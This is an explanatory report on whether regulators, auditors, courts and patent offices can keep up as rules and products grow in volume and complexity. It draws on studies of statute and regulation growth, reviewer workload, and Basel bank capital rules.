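# Can oversight institutions keep pace as AI speeds up the production of rules and systems?

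## What does it mean for oversight to keep pace?

Oversight means checking what other people do or make, with some power to act on the findings. An oversight institution is any body with that job, such as a regulator that licenses firms and enforces rules against them, an inspectorate that inspects kitchens and mines, an auditor who examines accounts, or a court that reviews the decisions of a lower court or an agency. Most of them have little control over how much there is to check, because that depends on what everyone else produces. Artificial intelligence has made it easier to produce filings, software, AI models and, some people warn, the text of laws. Scholars of public administration were asking whether checking can grow as fast as production well before AI had this effect, and many of the useful concepts are theirs.

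Oversight has four steps: receiving information, selecting cases, judging them and acting on them. The National Audit Office's *Principles of effective regulation* (2021), a guide from the UK's public spending watchdog, sets out much the same sequence, using food safety as one example. Local councils give each food business a risk rating, which helps them choose which to inspect. Officers check the premises for problems such as bacterial or allergen contamination. If they find something wrong, a regulator's response can range from advice to prosecution.

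A court of appeal gets its information from the two sides and mostly has to take the cases brought to it. An auditor usually starts work after the event. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, told a committee of the UK Parliament that auditors examine how officials spent the money, why they spent it that way and what can be learned, but that his office now also tries to step in while problems can still be avoided. Any institution can work only as fast as its slowest step, so an inspectorate that doubles its inspections but still has one lawyer will not bring many more prosecutions.

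### Volume, complexity, opacity and speed

An overseer can understand every case but have too many to review, or have only one product to examine and be unable to understand it. So it helps to distinguish four things that can increase: volume, complexity, opacity and the speed of change.

Volume is the number of items to check. Complexity is the amount of work each item takes to check, which a count doesn't measure. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical study of review in patent offices, courts and scientific journals, compares a ten-page patent application that has three claims (the statements of what the inventor would own) with a 120-page application that has fifty claims and eighty cited references. Each counts as one application in the office's statistics.

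Rules also add complexity by interacting. A hundred rules form 4,950 possible pairs and two hundred form 19,900, so doubling the number of rules roughly quadruples the number of pairs in which one could alter the effect of the other. These figures are upper limits, since most pairs never interact in practice. Even so, *The growth of policies, rules, and regulations*, a research review by Hinterleitner, Knill and Steinebach, concludes that each addition makes it harder and slower to work out what any one policy is doing. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (2026), which proposes automating exchanges between regulators and firms, argues that the mass of American rules increasingly exceeds what a human reviewer can recall and apply. The paper doesn't measure this, and agencies have long coped by dividing the rules among specialists. The worry is more convincing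 for a case like a nuclear plant, where many specialists' rules govern one application and someone has to combine their answers.

A system is opaque when an overseer cannot see parts of it, however long they look. This has little to do with size, since even a short program is opaque if its owner will not hand over the code, and a very long contract can be clear. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) judges that the agency's reviewers can still assess most of them, because most run fixed algorithms whose decision logic they can examine.

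The faster something changes, the sooner a judgement about it goes out of date. Approval of last year's version is little use if the maker has changed the product ten times since. For devices that adapt, the FDA lets the maker set out acceptable changes in advance, so that only changes outside that range need a fresh review. Rules can also change too fast. The *Editorial* to the 2025 outlook on regulation from the OECD, an association of mostly rich democracies, urges governments to anticipate new technology and adapt their rules in real time. That would keep the rules current, but inspectors would have to relearn them more often.

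### Too few hours, or too little knowledge

Administrative capacity is the staff, money, skills and information that a public body has for its work. A body can run short of it in two ways. In a shortage of capacity, the overseer could judge each case but has too few people or hours to judge them all. In a shortage of understanding, the overseer has enough time but lacks the knowledge, access or tools. A rough test is to imagine doubling the body's staff with people who have the same skills. If that would solve the problem, the shortage is one of capacity.

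Hiring helps with a shortage of capacity because two inspectors can visit twice as many kitchens as one. But when reviewers cannot interpret a trading model, adding more reviewers who also lack that knowledge does not bring them any closer to interpreting it.

According to the National Audit Office, Britain's Gambling Commission knew that it lacked skills in cryptocurrency and addictive technologies, at a time when online and mobile gambling accounted for 83% of the penalties of the past five years. Specialists would have helped more than extra staff trained to check betting shops, but the Commission could not raise its licence fees to pay for specialists. More money can fix a lack of expertise when people with that expertise are available to hire. It helps very little where a firm may lawfully withhold its records, or where, as with some AI models, even the developers cannot fully explain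 a result.

The FDA's problem is closer to the opposite, a shortage of time rather than expertise. Its reviewers understand most of the AI devices they see, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports workforce cuts of about 15% while submissions increase. In general, higher volume takes more of reviewers' time, while opacity makes their expertise insufficient. Complexity and speed do some of both. For example, a longer document takes longer to read, and past some point it also requires a reader with different expertise.

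### Stock, flow and the burden-capacity gap

A flow is what arrives over a period, such as the filings in a month or the new rules in a year. A stock is what exists at one moment, such as the rules in force, the systems in use, or the backlog of files awaiting a decision.

Suppose an office with no backlog receives 1,000 files a month and can decide 1,050. If filings rise by 10%, to 1,100, the backlog grows by 50 files a month. After two years, 1,200 files are waiting, a bit over a month's work. If filings then fall back to 1,000, the office again has only 50 decisions a month to spare, so it needs another two years to clear the backlog.

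Rules accumulate differently because each one creates work for as long as it stays in force. Hinterleitner and colleagues attribute the growing stock of rules to governments adopting more than they abolish. If the stock grows by 2% a year while the agency's staff stays flat and each rule brings the same amount of work, each official's burden after 24 years will be about 1.6 times the original (1.02 to the power of 24 is 1.61). An official who started with 50 rules would then have about 80, even though the load never grew by more than two rules in a single year. The OECD's *Way forward towards efficient and effective regulatory simplification* recommends evaluating existing rules more systematically, before the burden becomes excessive.

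That 1.6 is a ratio of burden to capacity, and political scientists calculate something similar for whole countries. In *Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities*, Fernández-i-Marín, Knill and colleagues (2024) define the implementation burden as the work that policies create for the public bodies that must apply, monitor and enforce them, excluding any burden on citizens. They divide this by administrative capacity to get the burden-capacity gap, which they found to vary considerably among 21 rich democracies. They estimate burden from the range of policies a government has adopted, and capacity from a composite score of how well its administration works. Because the two have no common unit, they can tell whether a gap is wide compared with other countries and years in their data, but not whether officials have enough hours to do the work.

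Naito multiplies the number of items, *V*, by the reviewer hours each one needs, *L*, and compares the product with the reviewer hours available, *C*. Proper review requires *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, or equivalently a coverage ratio, *C*/(*V* × *L*), of at least one. The office with 1,100 filings has a coverage ratio of 1,050/1,100, or about 0.95.

In the same model, hiring helps less the faster the load grows. If the load grows at a steady rate *g* and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the staff postpones overload by ln 2/ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 2.6 years at 30% growth, the rate Naito uses as an illustration, and 35 years at 2%, the growth rate of the rulebook.

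All of this assumes that review capacity does not compound as the load does. If reviewers' output also grew by a steady percentage, at least as fast as the load, an office that began with spare capacity would never run short. Naito assumes instead that AI assistance raises reviewers' throughput by a bounded factor, and has not fitted the model to any real office. The pessimism about hiring is therefore only as well supported as that assumption.

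### How a growing load stays out of sight

Some overload is easy to see. The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews US immigration judges' rulings. SCOTUSblog, a site that covers the US Supreme Court, reported that the board's pending appeals rose by 58% between September 2024 and December 2025. Almost a quarter of a million cases were waiting, and the board had fewer people to decide them.

Many overseers never build up such a backlog, because they meet their deadlines or quotas by giving each case less scrutiny. They read less of the file, take fewer samples, or trust a summary, sometimes one written by the party under review. An agency may also delay or drop whole duties, which Zink, Knill and Steinebach (2024) call policy triage in *Bureaucratic overload and organizational policy triage*. The office with 1,100 filings could avoid a backlog by spending just 4.5% less time on each file. On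 a nineteen-hour review that is 52 minutes, and a count of decisions would not show the cut.

A US patent examiner spends an average of nineteen hours on an application. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied what happens when examiners get less time, using the fact that each promotion to a higher pay grade cuts the hours allotted per application by 10 to 15%. They followed individual examiners through their promotions, across more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and separated the effect of lost time from that of added experience. By the time the allotted hours had fallen by about half, examiners were searching less for earlier inventions and their grant rates had risen by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. The extra patents look weak, because the inventions examiners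 approved after these promotions were less likely to win patents from the European and Japanese offices, which apply similar tests and spend more on each application.

Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, found a comparable effect in the courts. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government made the Board of Immigration Appeals speed through its backlog of deportation cases, and from 2002 tens of thousands of people appealed to the federal courts. Because of geography, most of the appeals went to two regional courts, one centred on New York and one on the West Coast, where caseloads rose by more than 40%. Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, which had nothing to do with the surge, and found that the two courts began to overturn lower-court rulings less often. The share of rulings they overturned fell by about four percentage points, from roughly 10% in New York and 13% in the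 West, while the other regions stayed fairly flat.

Something similar happened at the New York court in the late 1990s, when five of its thirteen seats were vacant. Reversals fell then too, and recovered once new judges arrived. A change in legal doctrine is unlikely to explain a fall and recovery within two years. Huang is cautious about interpreting the drop, because an overloaded court that defers to the trial judge may make fewer mistakes than one that overrules in a hurry. But litigants in unrelated cases were getting a different standard of review because another body had cleared its backlog, and the change did not appear in any published rule.

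The errors described in these two studies also seem to go in one direction. An examiner who cannot state a ground for refusing a patent must by law grant it, and a ruling stands unless the appeals court finds a reason to overturn or change it. When time runs short, reviews more often end in the outcome that applies if the overseer finds no problem, which tends to suit the party under review.

### What would count as keeping pace

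A backlog is the obvious sign that oversight is falling behind, and the age of the oldest files matters as much as their number. Depth of review is also evidence, and it can be measured by hours per file, the share of sites that inspectors visit, or how widely an examiner searches. The number of errors caught can mislead, though it should be the best evidence, because, as Naito points out, an institution observes only the errors it detects. Suppose one file in ten contains an error. An office that reviews 1,000 files and catches 80% of the errors finds 80 and misses 20. If the number of files grows to 1,600 and the catch rate falls to 50%, the office still finds 80 errors but now misses 80. Its annual report would show 60% more decisions and the same number of errors caught.

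Counting output can also make the work worse. Huang cites a warning from Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, about the "shame lists" that courts keep of overdue opinions. Posner warned that judges who believe they are being watched only for speed will work faster, and their decisions may get worse. Huang concedes that publishing reversal rates as well would reveal little about decision quality, since a court's reversal rate can fall simply because it receives a different mix of cases.

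The OECD would rather judge inspectorates by compliance, lower risk and social well-being, and its checklist for inspection systems adds efficiency and the satisfaction of the people affected. Those are the right goals, but evidence of whether they are being met arrives late. Accidents are rare, and a badly inspected bridge may stand for another thirty years. A quicker method is to have people with more time decide a random sample of finished cases again. Frakes and Wasserman came close to this when they looked up what foreign patent offices had decided about the same inventions. An overseer is keeping pace if its backlog is stable and rechecked cases reveal no more missed errors than they did before the load grew, however many decisions it issues.

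## How fast have laws and regulations grown?

The rules in force determine much of what regulators, inspectors and courts have to do. The most careful measurements of their growth cover federal law in the United States and Germany since the 1990s. Statutes, the laws that legislatures pass, have grown by about 2% a year in both countries. Most of the text of American federal law is regulations, which agencies write under powers that statutes give them. These regulations have grown by 1.5% to 3% a year, depending on whether one counts pages or words.

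### Statutes in the United States and Germany

Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, counted the words in all US and German federal statutes in force each year from 1994 to 2018. The US text came from the US Code, the official compilation of general and permanent federal laws, and the German text from juris, a legal database company. American statutes grew from 14.0 to 21.2 million words, or about 1.7% a year, and German statutes from 4.5 to 7.4 million, or about 2.1% a year. At those rates, the American text would double in about 40 years and the German text in about 33.

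Counting laws would miss most of this growth. Germany had about 1,550 federal acts of more than a paragraph in 1994, over 1,800 in 2005 and about 1,600 in 2018, because it deliberately cut the number in between, but the text still grew by 64% over the whole period. Even the word count understates the work of keeping up, because it subtracts deletions from additions. If a legislature replaces a thousand words with a thousand others, the total stays the same, but the people who apply the law have a thousand new words to learn.

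Katz and colleagues turned each country's statutes into a network to see how their structure had changed. Each chapter, section and subsection was a point, linked to the larger unit containing it, and sections were also linked to the sections they cited. The American network grew mainly by adding units, which rose by 83%, while cross-references rose by 53%. In Germany, cross-references rose by 81% and units by 34%. The researchers suspect that drafters use headings and cross-references as substitutes when they fit new material into old law. Either way, a reader has to combine passages from more places to understand one rule.

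Official headings were little help in showing which subjects had grown. Title 42 of the US Code, on public health and welfare, also contains rules on energy policy and space activities. So the researchers used cross-references to group the laws by subject. They treated each American chapter, and each German law or book of a large code, as a single point in a network. They then ran an algorithm called Infomap, which simulates a reader following references at random and clusters the chapters among which the reader keeps circling. Because the results vary by chance, they ran it 1,000 times for each year and linked two chapters only if they had landed in the same cluster in at least 95% of the runs. Finally, they matched clusters from year to year by the text they shared, and labelled the 20 largest families of clusters in each country by topic.

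Katz and colleagues conclude that the growth came mainly from the expansion of the welfare state, backed by an expansion of the tax state. Social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest in both Germany and the United States, and taxes, environmental protection and immigration also grew strongly. But the families of law they labelled account for about 80% of the growth in Germany and only about half in the United States, so their conclusion is better supported for Germany. It also gives finance less prominence than its growth rate would justify.

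### Regulations, in words and in pages

A statute may require an agency to keep drinking water safe but let the agency set the limit for lead. Studying statutes alone therefore misses much of the detail that inspectors use. *Measuring Law Over Time* (Coupette, Beckedorf and colleagues, 2021) covers federal regulations as well as statutes, from 1998 to 2019.

| Federal law | Words, 1998 | Words, 2019 | Change in words | Change in cross-references within the same type of law |
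|---|---|---|---|---|
| US statutes | 15.2 million | 21.4 million | +41% | +40% |
| US regulations | 43.9 million | 84.3 million | +92% | +159% |
| German statutes | 5.0 million | 7.7 million | +54% | +67% |
| German regulations | 3.9 million | 5.4 million | +39% | +41% |

Regulations account for 87% of the words added to American federal law. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would have needed just under two years to read the federal statutes and regulations in force in 1998, and almost three and a half years to read those in force in 2019. In Germany, most of the growth came from statutes, so the German parliament seems to write more of the detail itself.

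American regulations have grown more slowly by official page count than by word count. The Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the general and permanent rules in force, had 71,224 pages in 1975 and 188,343 in 2021, according to the Federal Register (2023). Between 1998 and 2019 its page count rose 38%, or about 1.5% a year, while Coupette and colleagues found that its word count rose 92%, or about 3.2% a year. If both figures are right, the average page grew from 325 words to 453. Denser printing may explain some of that. Coupette and colleagues also warn that their digital sources may be incomplete. If the early files lacked more text than the later ones, the word count would exaggerate the growth.

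All these figures describe the stock of rules. The flow of new rules appears in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, which prints proposed and final rules along with many notices. Its length varies with politics, because administrations hurry rules out in their last year and their successors start slowly. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Reviewing the Second Trump Administration’s First Year with RegStats* (2026) gives a record 107,262 pages for 2024, the last full year of the Biden administration, and 61,584 for 2025, a fall of 43%. The 2025 figure is close to the 61,950 pages that the Federal Register (2024) lists for 2017, the first year of Donald Trump's first term.

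Agencies issued 2,441 final rules in 2025, the fewest in any full year since at least 1976, according to the Federal Register's *Category Statistics*. The peak was 7,745, in 1980. By late June 2026, agencies had issued another 1,303, a pace of about 2,700 a year. Ballotpedia (2026), a site that tracks American politics, counted 16,150 Federal Register pages in the first quarter, also slightly ahead of the 2025 pace.

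Such swings have had little effect on the total stock of regulations. In 2017 the Federal Register shrank by 36%, but the Code of Federal Regulations still gained about 1,300 pages, and at the end of Trump's first term it was slightly longer than before he took office. Agencies have to repeal a rule by the same procedure they used to issue it, so a large programme of deregulation would produce more final rules and more pages in the Federal Register. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center makes this point about 2025, when the administration promised deregulation and the count of final rules fell. A short Federal Register mostly means that agencies issued and repealed few rules.

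### What the counts miss

Page and word counts measure how much there is to read, not how much the rules require of people. Even the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns for less regulation, acknowledges in *Numbers of rules and page counts in the Federal Register* that a short rule may be costly and a long one fairly cheap. About four-fifths of the documents in the 2025 Federal Register were notices, which are not rules.

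The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, built the RegData database to measure regulatory requirements more directly. RegData counts five expressions as restrictions: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". It also estimates from the wording which industries a passage concerns, which a page count cannot do. But it gives a rule for every employer in the country the same weight as a rule for three factories. The count also depends on drafting. "The operator must" followed by a list of ten duties counts as one restriction, while the same duties written as ten sentences count as ten.

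Cross-references are a better measure of how hard the text is to use. They rose 159% within American regulations, but Coupette and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of navigating the law has grown more slowly than the number of references, because references are concentrated on a few well-known sections. More than 2,700 other sections cite a single one on public access to agency records, for example, and a lawyer who has learned that section doesn't need to look it up each time. About 45% of American sections in 2019 neither cited another section nor were cited by one, compared with fewer than 30% in Germany. The researchers' method detected only references in common formats, though, so some of those sections probably have links that it missed.

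In *Law Is Code* (2015), Li, Azar and colleagues treated the US Code as a large computer program. Software engineers worry more about how many of a program's parts depend on one another, and how many branches it has, than about its length. The legal counterpart of a branch is a condition, which the researchers detected from words such as "if" and "except". A rule with five independent yes-or-no conditions covers 32 combinations of facts, though a drafter can write it in one sentence. The economists Colliard and Georg have since applied a related software measure to banking rules. A count of conditions gives an easy one ("if the applicant is under 18") the same weight as a hard one ("if the risk is unreasonable").

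In *Policy complexity in the European Union, 1993 – today*, Hurka, Haag and Kaplaner (2021) analysed more than 6,000 proposals by the European Commission, which drafts EU laws. They measured a proposal's size by counting its recitals (the numbered reasons at the start) and the paragraphs and points that follow. For the main legislative procedures, the average proposal grew roughly sixfold between 1993 and early 2021. The provisions also became more detailed and the vocabulary more varied.

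The proposals also became harder to read. Hurka and colleagues scored them with the Lix formula, which adds the average number of words in a sentence to the percentage of words longer than six letters. A text with 25-word sentences in which 37% of the words are long scores 62, about the average in their data. But references to other laws levelled off around 2010, and proposals no longer grew significantly under Jean-Claude Juncker, who became Commission president in 2014 and wanted to narrow the scope of new laws. The sixfold rise is in new proposals, before the EU's Parliament and Council amend them. It does not show that the EU's body of law grew sixfold, so it is not directly comparable with the American and German figures.

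### Why rules accumulate

Some of the growth reflects demand. Katz and colleagues started from the idea that a more diverse and interconnected society needs more diverse and interconnected rules, and the growth of welfare and financial law fits this. However, they measured only the law, so they cannot say how much of its growth was caused by changes in society.

Bargaining also adds text. A bill's sponsors can often win over an opponent by writing in an exception, which then needs a definition of who qualifies. Hurka and colleagues recall that Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, complained in 1992 that compromises in the Council, where national governments negotiate, had become "too complicated, even incomprehensible". They also cite research showing that drafters use recitals to build compromises. In The Loop's *Complex laws are the price of inclusive democracy*, a political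 scientist who examined 1,771 Commission proposals goes further, treating complexity as a downside of letting more people take part in the decision.

Divided government can therefore lead to fewer but longer laws, because more parties can block a law and those that pass may carry more concessions. In Italy after the Cold War, weak majorities made laws longer in another way. *From Weber to Kafka* (Gratton, Guiso and colleagues, 2021) reports that governments began to bundle unrelated matters into one law to reduce the risk of losing votes in parliament. The average law grew from 3.7 pages to 12.8.

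Gratton and colleagues also offer a theory of why politicians pass laws that nobody needs. In their model, each politician has one reform to pass or drop, and wants voters to think well of her at the end of the parliamentary term. Competent politicians sometimes have a good reform and incompetent ones never do, but voters cannot tell a good reform from a bad one until the bureaucracy implements it. An incompetent politician can therefore look competent by passing a bad reform, unless the bureaucracy implements it before the term ends.

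The temptation depends on how fast the bureaucracy works. Let *π* be the share of politicians who are competent, *p* the chance that a competent one has a good reform, and *η* the chance that officials implement a reform within the term. In equilibrium an incompetent politician passes her reform with probability

*σ* = *p* − *p*(1 − *p*)*η* / [(1 − *π*)(1 − *pη*)],

or zero where the formula would give a negative number. Suppose that *π* and *p* are both one half. If officials implement at least two-thirds of reforms within the term, incompetent politicians pass nothing. If they implement half, *σ* is about 17%, and if they implement a fifth, 39%.

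Unimplemented reforms accumulate, and in the model officials slow down sharply once the backlog passes a certain size. A country can then settle into either of two stable states. With the same illustrative numbers, a bureaucracy that implements 70% of its reforms each term ends up with a small backlog. One that implements 20% ends up with a backlog about seventeen times as large, because it works more slowly and because its slowness encourages more bad laws. A brief period of political instability can push a country from the first state into the second, and it may stay there after the instability ends. New rules can therefore overload an administration, and the overload leads to more new rules. Naito's model of review leaves out this feedback because it uses a fixed rate of growth.

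Repeal would help, but politicians in the model have little reason to attempt it. Voters never find out whether an old reform was bad, so a politician who repeals it gets no credit. Germany did clean up its law in 2006, through eight laws designed to remove old provisions. Coupette and colleagues found that the number of words, sections and references fell that year in both statutes and regulations. But by 2019, German federal law was much longer than it had been in 1998.

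The Italian record fits the theory fairly well. The end of the Cold War broke up a party system that had kept the same party at the centre of every government since 1948. The expected length of a parliamentary career fell from 11.5 years to 6.5. Gratton and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 laws and found that parliament went from writing 261,000 new words of law a quarter to 475,000. References to other laws roughly doubled, to about 12 per thousand words. Germany had no such jump, although it also experienced the end of the Cold War and signed the same EU treaty in 1992.

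Gratton and colleagues then compared individual members of parliament, using labour-market earnings as a stand-in for competence. In parliaments that ended early, the less competent members introduced 18% more bills and passed 30% more laws, and they were more likely than average to win re-election. Earnings are a crude measure of a legislator's competence, and the comparison covers only seven parliaments, three of which ended early. The evidence that more laws made the bureaucracy worse is weaker still. It relies on an expert rating that slipped from 3.1 to 2.8 on a four-point scale, and on how often the word "bureaucracy" appeared on a newspaper's front page.

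### Does longer law do harm?

Longer laws can provide more certainty. Suppose a firm is considering building a machine that makes parts for a single customer. Once the firm has paid for the machine, the customer can insist on a lower price because nobody else wants the parts. A firm that foresees this may never build the machine. A law that spells out what each side owes in each situation reduces this risk, but it needs more words than a law that leaves those details to be argued over later.

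Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2025), in *More Laws, More Growth?*, tested this idea on legislation in US states from 1965 to 2012. Because a booming state might pass more laws as a result of the boom, they predicted each state's legislation from the topics other states were legislating on, weighted by how much the state had written on each topic in the past. For example, a rise in insurance laws elsewhere should matter most to a state that has always written a lot of insurance law, whatever its own economy is doing. The extra legislation predicted this way led to more economic growth, and the effect came from contingent clauses, which set out what follows if a given condition holds.

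King's College London's *Does more law equal more growth?* found that economic legislation helped growth more than social legislation did, and that the gain was larger in states whose law was initially less complete. This pattern suggests diminishing returns. A column on the study, VoxEU's *Regulation and economic growth*, adds that in countries with weaker and less accountable institutions, more complete law might only add complexity.

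Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto (2020), in *The Cumulative Cost of Regulations*, reached a much more pessimistic estimate. They used RegData to follow 22 American industries from 1977 to 2012, and calculated that federal regulation had reduced economic growth by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. Their model implies that the economy would have been about 25% larger by 2012 if regulation had stayed at its 1980 level. The figure depends heavily on the model, in which regulation diverts investment away from innovation, and on treating every "shall" and "must" in an industry's rules as equally costly. Economic output also excludes much of the intended benefit of safety and environmental rules, such as preventing deaths.

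The two results can both be true because one concerns new state laws, many of which clarify the legal position of private parties, and the other concerns accumulated federal restrictions. The state study separates cause from effect more convincingly, so there is good evidence that more law is not always bad for growth. But neither study measures the work that rules create for the people who enforce them, and a clause that helps an investor may give an inspector another condition to check.

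In the EU, national governments have to put directives, a type of EU law, into effect themselves. In *Policy complexity and implementation performance in the European Union*, Haag, Hurka and Kaplaner (2024) examined about 1,000 directives from 1994 to 2022 and found that governments implemented the more complex ones less successfully. Some of this may be due to the subject matter, since a hard problem tends to make a directive both more complicated and harder to implement.

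Gratton and colleagues quote a newspaper's count of more than 1,100 laws, decrees, directives and other measures that Italian authorities issued about L'Aquila in the four years after its 2009 earthquake. They also cite a 2016 survey in which 1,688 Italian government officials named the main things that slowed them down. Excessive legislation was the most common answer, given by 67%, while fewer than a third mentioned a lack of resources.

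## What does finance show about complex products and complex rules?

In banking, the rules and the products they cover have grown more complicated together. A bank finds a new way to package loans or measure risk, regulators write rules for it, and the bank then looks for an alternative that the new rules restrict less. Other overseers face similar cycles, but finance has records of page counts, staff numbers and which banks failed, so researchers can test whether the extra detail helped.

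### Capital, risk weights and the Basel accords

A bank pays for its loans and other assets mostly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with capital, which is mainly its shareholders' money. Capital absorbs losses, so a bank with $100 million of assets and $4 million of capital becomes insolvent if its assets lose more than 4% of their value. That 4% is the bank's leverage ratio, its capital divided by its total assets. The simplest way to regulate a bank is to set a minimum leverage ratio. In 1988 the Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, chose a finer measure. Its first accord, now called Basel I, gave each kind of asset a risk weight between zero and 100% and required capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. A bank needed $8 million of capital to lend $100 million to companies, which had a risk weight of 100%, but only $1.6 million to lend the same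 amount to banks in rich countries, which had a risk weight of 20%.

Basel I had only five weights, and a bank could calculate its requirement with pen and paper. In 1996 the committee allowed banks to use their own statistical models for trading risks, and in 2004 Basel II let them do the same for loans. Basel III followed in 2010, after the financial crisis, with higher requirements and an international minimum leverage ratio of 3%.

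*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech Andrew Haldane gave as the Bank of England's director for financial stability, argued that the growth in detail had been a mistake. A dog can catch a frisbee without solving the mechanics of its flight, by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. The speech argued that bank regulation needed similar rules of thumb. Regulators and banks have to fit detailed rules to past data, and they have too little of it. A model of loan losses might draw on 20 to 30 years of data, barely one cycle of boom and crisis, so it may reflect accidents of that period rather than lasting patterns.

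Basel I ran to 30 pages, Basel II to 347, and the Basel III documents to 616. In American law, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from dealing in securities, had 37 pages, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had 848. Dodd-Frank also required agencies to write almost 400 further rules, and the first third of those added 8,843 pages. The American comparison is a little unfair, because Congress spread its response to the Depression over several acts, while Dodd-Frank covers many subjects in one. The Basel comparison is fairer, but its page counts probably understate the change. Haldane and Madouros estimate that the number of calculations behind a large bank's capital ratio rose from single figures to several million.

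The number of supervisors grew too. Britain had one for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 in 2011. The United States went from one regulator for every three banks in 1935 to three regulators for every bank in 2012. Part of the American change came from a fall in the number of banks, which the ratios imply was more than half, while regulatory staff roughly quadrupled, from 4,500 to 18,500.

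A British bank's regulatory return grew fifty-fold, from about 150 entries in 1974 to more than 7,500 by 2012. The number of British supervisors had grown almost forty-fold since the late 1970s, so hiring nearly kept up with the forms but fell far behind the calculations behind them. Haldane and Madouros doubted that further hiring would help, since it can lower supervisors' average experience, and a system-wide crisis may come only once or twice a century. They wanted fewer, much more experienced supervisors working from a shorter rulebook.

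### Which ratio predicted failure?

Haldane and Madouros tested risk-weighted ratios and leverage ratios on about 100 of the world's largest banks, all with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006. They counted 37 banks as failed because the authorities had to wind them down or intervene to support them. Before the crisis, these banks had much the same risk-weighted ratios as the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a difference significant at the 1% level. In a statistical model that included both ratios, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

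The result reversed among about 8,500 American banks, most of them small and regional. Of these, 442 failed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure while the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that the risk weights capture small banks' risks fairly well because their businesses are simpler. They also suggest that, because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, those that wanted more risk may have bought riskier assets instead of borrowing more. The ratio would then have stopped distinguishing weak banks from strong ones.

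To see which explanation was better supported, they fitted a model with five standard indicators of a bank's health to random samples of the American banks, and used it to predict failures among the others. With samples of 100 banks, the model did worse than each of its indicators alone. Even with samples of 1,000, it did worse than a single measure of liquidity, meaning cash and other assets a bank can quickly turn into cash.

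This is good evidence that a complicated model needs a lot of data. Regulators would most like to know whether a leverage ratio still gives a warning once they enforce it, but this evidence doesn't show that. The global sample doesn't show it either, because no international minimum existed before the crisis. A simple rule can also be too weak. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to guard against failure in that crisis, more than twice the Basel III minimum.

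### Simple limits can be gamed as well

A leverage limit requires as much capital for a safe asset as for a risky one. At a minimum of 4%, a bank needs $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of assets, whether they are government bonds or speculative loans. The loans pay more interest, so the rule gives the bank an incentive to choose them. The Basel Committee's *The regulatory framework* (2013), a discussion paper, says the committee preferred risk weights in 1988 partly because they did not deter banks from holding low-risk assets.

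Risk weights did not stop banks from gaming the rules. Under Basel I, banks reduced their capital requirements by turning loans into securities, moving risks off their balance sheets, and shifting assets into the part of the bank that held them for trading, where the rules were lighter. Basel II was partly an attempt to stop this by matching requirements more closely to banks' own estimates of their risks. But a bank has a reason to build a model that produces low risk estimates if that model sets its capital requirement. The Basel Committee reports signs that different banks' models produced estimates for similar portfolios that varied by more than it had expected.

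A large international bank may use hundreds of those models, and the committee worried that only a small pool of supervisors had the expertise to assess them. Validating models also leaves these specialists less time to examine the rest of the bank. In a speech quoted in beSpacific's *Simplicity, risk sensitivity and comparability* (2013), Wayne Byres, then the committee's secretary general, said that models that are too simple produce results that do not reflect reality, but if models are too complex, hardly anyone can say whether their results are realistic.

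The committee kept risk weights at the centre and used the leverage ratio as a backstop. The two limits together restrain both banks that hold many risky assets and banks whose models understate their risks. Haldane and Madouros also favoured two limits, but they wanted to give them equal standing, or even to put leverage first for the largest banks. Their results support using both, since each ratio failed to predict trouble in one of their samples. The committee concedes that having two limits makes the rulebook longer.

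It also offers an explanation for why banking rules become more detailed, in which politicians play little part. Senior supervisors and bankers may like a simple framework that they can apply flexibly. Compliance staff at both the agency and the bank want to know exactly what is allowed, and each hard case they raise tends to lead to a more specific rule. Some of the implementation burden therefore comes from requests by the same staff who bear it.

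### Counting the parts of a rule

Page counts were the main evidence that banking rules had become too complex, but a rule may be long only because it is carefully explained. *Measuring Regulatory Complexity* (Colliard and Georg, 2023) treats a regulation as an algorithm that takes in facts about a bank and produces a decision, such as a higher capital requirement. It then uses a method from software engineering to count the algorithm's operands and operators. Operands are the things a rule refers to, such as a type of asset or a percentage. Operators are the words or symbols that act on them, such as "if", "and" or "shall".

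Basel I's treatment of loans to banks in rich countries (members of the OECD) can be written as a line of code, roughly: if the asset class is "claims", and the issuer is "bank", and the issuer's country is "OECD", then set the risk weight to 0.2. The line has eight operands: four attributes (asset class, issuer, country and risk weight) and their four values. It also has eight operators: one "if", two "ands", one "then", three tests of an attribute's value, and the instruction that sets the weight. Only that instruction imposes a requirement, so the line counts as one rule. Another condition, such as a maximum length for the loan, would add operands and operators but no new rule.

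Colliard and Georg tested which features of a set of rules make it harder to apply. They gave 118 finance students, who had taken a course on financial regulation, a simplified bank balance sheet and random sets of rules in the style of Basel I. Each student calculated the bank's risk-weighted assets under nine sets of rules, and 69% of the answers were right. Among sets of the same length, adding one rule to an average of about five cut the chance of a correct answer from 68.6% to 53.8%. One extra distinct operand raised the average time for a correct answer from 132 seconds to 145. Once the researchers accounted for the number of rules, length had no detectable effect on accuracy.

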